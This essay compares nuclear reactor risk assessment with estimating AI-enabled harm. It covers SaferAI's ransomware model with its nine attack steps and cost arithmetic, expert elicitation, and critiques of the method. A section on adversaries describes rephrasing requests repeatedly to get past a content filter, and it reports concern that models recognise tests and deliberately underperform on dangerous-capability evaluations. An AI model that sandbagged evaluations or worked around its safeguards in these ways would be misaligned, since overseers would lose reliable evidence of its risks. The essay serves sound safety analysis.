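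*The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a 2013 LessWrong essay, examined a claim that WASH-1400 had correctly predicted details of the accident at Three Mile Island. It concluded that the case had little relevance to whether anyone could know what to do about AI, because many people were already worried about reactor accidents, the subject was highly specialised, and the study had made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few important ones. A reader could search its 21 volumes after the accident and pick out the predictions that had come true.

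These are good reasons not to treat WASH-1400 as proof that experts can foresee the effects of a new technology. They matter less to SaferAI's argument, which is about making an estimate open to criticism. The objection that predictions were picked afterwards is also weaker for the study's ranking of small leaks above large pipe breaks, because that ranking was one of its main results.

### A ransomware attack in nine steps

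The most detailed of the nine risk models covers ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In the model, groups of about ten skilled people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a flaw in software that the company exposes to the internet. They steal data as well as encrypting it, so that they can also threaten to publish it.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly harm without AI. They assumed that 700 gangs rent ransomware from its developers and that about 200 of these have ten members. They then assumed that 40 percent of those 200 attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of these attackers both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of the gangs that do both get in through a software flaw, which leaves roughly ten gangs.

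They had no direct data on how many attacks each group attempts. An estimate from the working time available gave 150 a year, one from known successes gave 350, and one from the income a group would need to keep its members motivated gave 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the estimate from working time.

They estimated an attack's chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, and the probability of each step is conditional on the previous one succeeding.

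| Step | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finding important systems and data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping control of the infected machines | 90% | 80–100% |
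| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |

The most likely values multiply to 6.4 percent. Each successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, on the assumption that 30 percent of victims pay about $550,000. With the total rounded to $0.8 million, the yearly harm is:

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

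The arithmetic is the same as for a broken pipe in a reactor, but much less of the input comes from counting. Murray and colleagues estimate that there are between 1 and 40 groups. Varying only that number changes the estimated yearly harm from $10 million to $410 million.

They also checked the result against a figure from outside the risk model. The ten groups, with 100 people in total, would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned at that rate, ransoms worldwide would total $600 million a year. A published estimate for 2024 is $813 million. The match is encouraging, but the check is not independent, because the 3,000 figure comes from the same assumption of 700 gangs.

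### Adding AI to the estimate

The next stage was to estimate how each input would change if the attackers had AI. Murray and colleagues measured AI ability by scores on two existing tests: Cybench, which has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated, for example, the chance of completing a step with help from an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

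The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other eight risk models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of people, instructing it to answer as five different experts. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges, taking all the values in each draw from a single expert. This kept the experts' disagreements in the final distribution, as NUREG-1150 had done with its panels.

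The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that could solve every problem in both tests raised it further. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates for the AI of 2025 ran from about $9 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th, a 200-fold range, compared with the 25-fold range that corresponds to WASH-1400's error factor of 5. By this measure, SaferAI was much more candid about its uncertainty than Rasmussen's team.

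The human experts expected much more damage from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups roughly agreed on the chance of success at each step but differed on quantities such as the number of attackers, where Claude's estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

In the two scenarios where AI seemed to reduce the harm, spying by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, the result may partly be a statistical artifact. Claude predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but it also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI. Narrowing a lopsided range lowers its mean even if the most likely value stays the same. Nobody could have found this cause from a verbal rating of "slightly lower risk". Murray and colleagues reported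 the problem and advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) proposes a related method that uses Bayesian networks to help set limits on cyber risk. These networks are diagrams that show how the probability of one event depends on others.

### Whether to ask about the parts or the total

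When SaferAI presented its method online, a commenter named Fabien argued that experts would give better estimates if they were given a description of a new AI and asked how much damage they expected. Fabien thought that multiplying many narrow estimates leaves out the considerations that determine the total, such as that attacks might become far more common if they became very profitable, or that companies might improve their defences once their losses grew. Fabien also thought that experts who agree on the narrow questions may still disagree about how to combine them, and that SaferAI's choice of formula hides this disagreement.

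In the ransomware model, for example, if AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, the estimated harm rises from $102 million to $205 million a year. If the higher profits also attract three times as many groups, the harm is about $610 million. If companies instead respond with better backups that halve the success rate, the harm returns to $102 million. Experts could allow for such reactions informally when they estimated the number of groups, but the formula doesn't connect that number to the success rate.

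Jakub Krys, who answered for SaferAI, conceded much of this. He called the assumption that the inputs are independent a limitation, and said the method's biggest drawback was probably its static picture of attackers and defenders. SaferAI could represent the connections between inputs mathematically, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each one was, and poor estimates might make the result worse.

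Krys still preferred asking experts narrow questions to asking them for a single total. Experts had told SaferAI that narrow questions were easier to reason about, and some older research on expert judgement supports breaking a question into parts. Experts who give only a total may also have different attacks in mind, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or are answering different questions. Defenders also can't tell from a single total which step of an attack to concentrate on. Krys acknowledged that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. SaferAI had not tested this, but hoped to collect both kinds of estimate and use one to check the other.

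GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to what Fabien wanted. GovAI asked respondents about the damage from worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. When respondents assumed wide availability of AI that let moderately skilled attackers write elite-level exploits, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI warned that its sample was small and the underlying evidence fragmentary, so estimates remain uncertain even when respondents are asked about damage directly.

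Breaking a risk into parts helps most when people know more about the parts than about the whole, as reactor engineers did in the 1970s. Ransomware is nearly the opposite case. Analysts publish estimates of total ransom payments every year, but criminals do not report how many attacks they attempt or at which step they fail. Estimating the parts still helps defenders decide where to act, but an observed total is probably a better guide to the amount of harm. For a catastrophe caused by AI, there is no observed total and little data on the parts. Krys agreed that the risk of losing control of AI differs greatly from the nuclear case, and said SaferAI was taking a more qualitative approach to it.

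### Accident paths nobody can list in advance

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, raises a problem that better data would not solve. Traditional PRA assumes that analysts can broadly identify the ways a system may fail before they calculate anything. That assumption is reasonable for a machine with well-understood parts and a limited range of operation. But language models work in open-ended settings, the reasons for their decisions are obscure, and they can fail in ways that conceal the error. Murray, Krys and a third SaferAI researcher co-wrote the paper, so even people who want PRA methods to succeed concede the problem.

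Reactor analysts can also miss important accidents, but their omissions are easier to find. Those who studied Zion and Indian Point missed an important accident, a broken cooling-water pipe. The pipe was on the plant's drawings, so an outside reviewer could find the omission by checking them system by system. Reviewers have no comparable drawing of everything people may do with a language model.

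Wisakanto and colleagues designed their PRA for AI framework to make the search more systematic. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors start from a classified list of an AI system's features instead of a list of familiar disasters. The list covers the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. For each feature, assessors ask how it could cause harm, including through incompetence. They work forward from the feature to possible harms and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible, much as reactor analysts do with event trees and fault trees.

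The assessors then assign each path's likelihood and severity a band rather than an exact figure, and record the evidence and assumptions behind their choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, although Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper.

The framework should reduce the number of paths that assessors forget. It cannot give them failure rates, so someone still has to judge which band each path belongs in. But a band with stated limits is easier to check than a rating of "very low".

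### Adversaries

Engineers developed PRA for systems with many parts that they can understand and test individually. The hard question is how often the parts will fail together. An AI system may have fewer parts, but the most important one is a model whose workings nobody understands well. Many of the worst dangers also involve an adversary, which may be a person trying to misuse the model or, if training has gone badly wrong, the model itself.

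A random fault is equally likely whether or not it would do harm, but an adversary looks for the weak point. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests. If each customer makes one such request by accident, one in 100 gets through. With the same measured failure rate, a person who tries 300 different wordings, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one past the filter.

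Reactor analysts never solved this problem, and they left sabotage out of their studies. That omission was a peripheral gap for reactors, but deliberate harm is central to most of the threat models in AI risk reports.

Analysts can sometimes calculate risk even when adversaries are involved. Murray and colleagues can estimate the number of ransomware attacks because there are many attackers who behave similarly from year to year. Nothing comparable exists for people who would try to start a pandemic, or for models with dangerous hidden goals.

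A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Collman and colleagues worry that capable models will deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, especially after a large jump in ability, when the tests matter most. They point out that in mature industries the system under assessment "cannot actively subvert the assessment itself". Valves sometimes perform better in a test than in an accident, but this is because the test lacks a physical condition, such as steam, that engineers can add.

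In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) agree that safety and security have historically been separate fields, but they think AI developers have borrowed too little from safety engineering and still have much to learn from it. British nuclear regulators introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in industries like nuclear power start the case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. In AI, most of the work on safety cases concerns the decision to release a finished model, and relies on tests that found no problem. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, rather than because test planes don't crash.

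This is a fair criticism, and an AI company could act on it by documenting how its training choices affect risk. But AI developers know less about this than aircraft engineers, who know fairly well which design decisions make an engine safer. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Training adjusts billions of numbers to fit data, so developers in effect grow a model instead of assembling it from parts they designed, and they have no blueprint of its internal logic.

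Touzet and colleagues also compared five industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine calculated probabilities with firm guarantees against the outcomes they consider unacceptable. In US reactor regulation, for example, an owner with a good PRA result must still preserve the plant's layers of defence. AI developers can offer few firm guarantees about how a model will behave. If regulators accepted a calculated risk without such guarantees, they would have to rely on the calculation more than they do for reactors, with less evidence behind it. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into AI systems whose safety developers could prove.

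### Which reactor lessons depend on these differences

Some reactor practices work only because of how reactors are built and run.

| Reactor practice | What it relies on | The difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating accident frequency from failure rates | Long records of faults in pumps, valves and other parts | Companies can count minor misbehaviour but cannot say how often it would lead to catastrophe |
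| Finding common causes of failure | Drawings that show which systems share power or cooling | Nobody can read a model's weaknesses off a design |
| Measuring reliability by testing | Equipment that does not react to being tested | Models may recognise tests, and attackers adapt to safeguards |
| Learning from years without an accident | Designs that change little for decades | Companies replace models within months |

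The last difficulty also affects SaferAI's estimates. To represent the best AI at the time, SaferAI assumed one model that solved 55 percent of Cybench and another that solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench. Nine months after the study came out, OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Asking human experts again takes weeks or months. Simulated experts are much faster, but SaferAI has compared them with people on only one scenario.

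The first two practices carry over better to the safeguards around a model than to the model itself, because people design the filters, access controls and monitoring, and engineers can diagram how they connect. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters was an ordinary fault in such a system. Listing every route by which people could reach the models, and noting whether the filters ran on each, would have exposed the gap without any theory of how the models think. A company could also keep records of how often each safeguard is down, as reactor owners do for pumps.

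*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes SaferAI's general approach, treats risk models and safety cases as complementary. A safety case defends one line of argument, while a risk model is supposed to cover every path to harm, including those the argument leaves out.

The lessons about review, disclosure and stated uncertainty depend much less on the technology. Better records of valve failures would not have made the WASH-1400 team label its guesses or answer its critics. An estimate based on less data relies more on judgement, so it matters more that readers know whose judgement it was, how far the experts disagreed and whether anyone independent has reviewed the estimate.

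Even these lessons need some adjustment. Reviewers of AI reports have to work faster than the Lewis group did, and publishing the reports in full could help an attacker, whereas publishing a pump's failure rate usually does not. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation together with tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. For example, a company could give reviewers the weaknesses of each safeguard and give the public the resulting range of risk.
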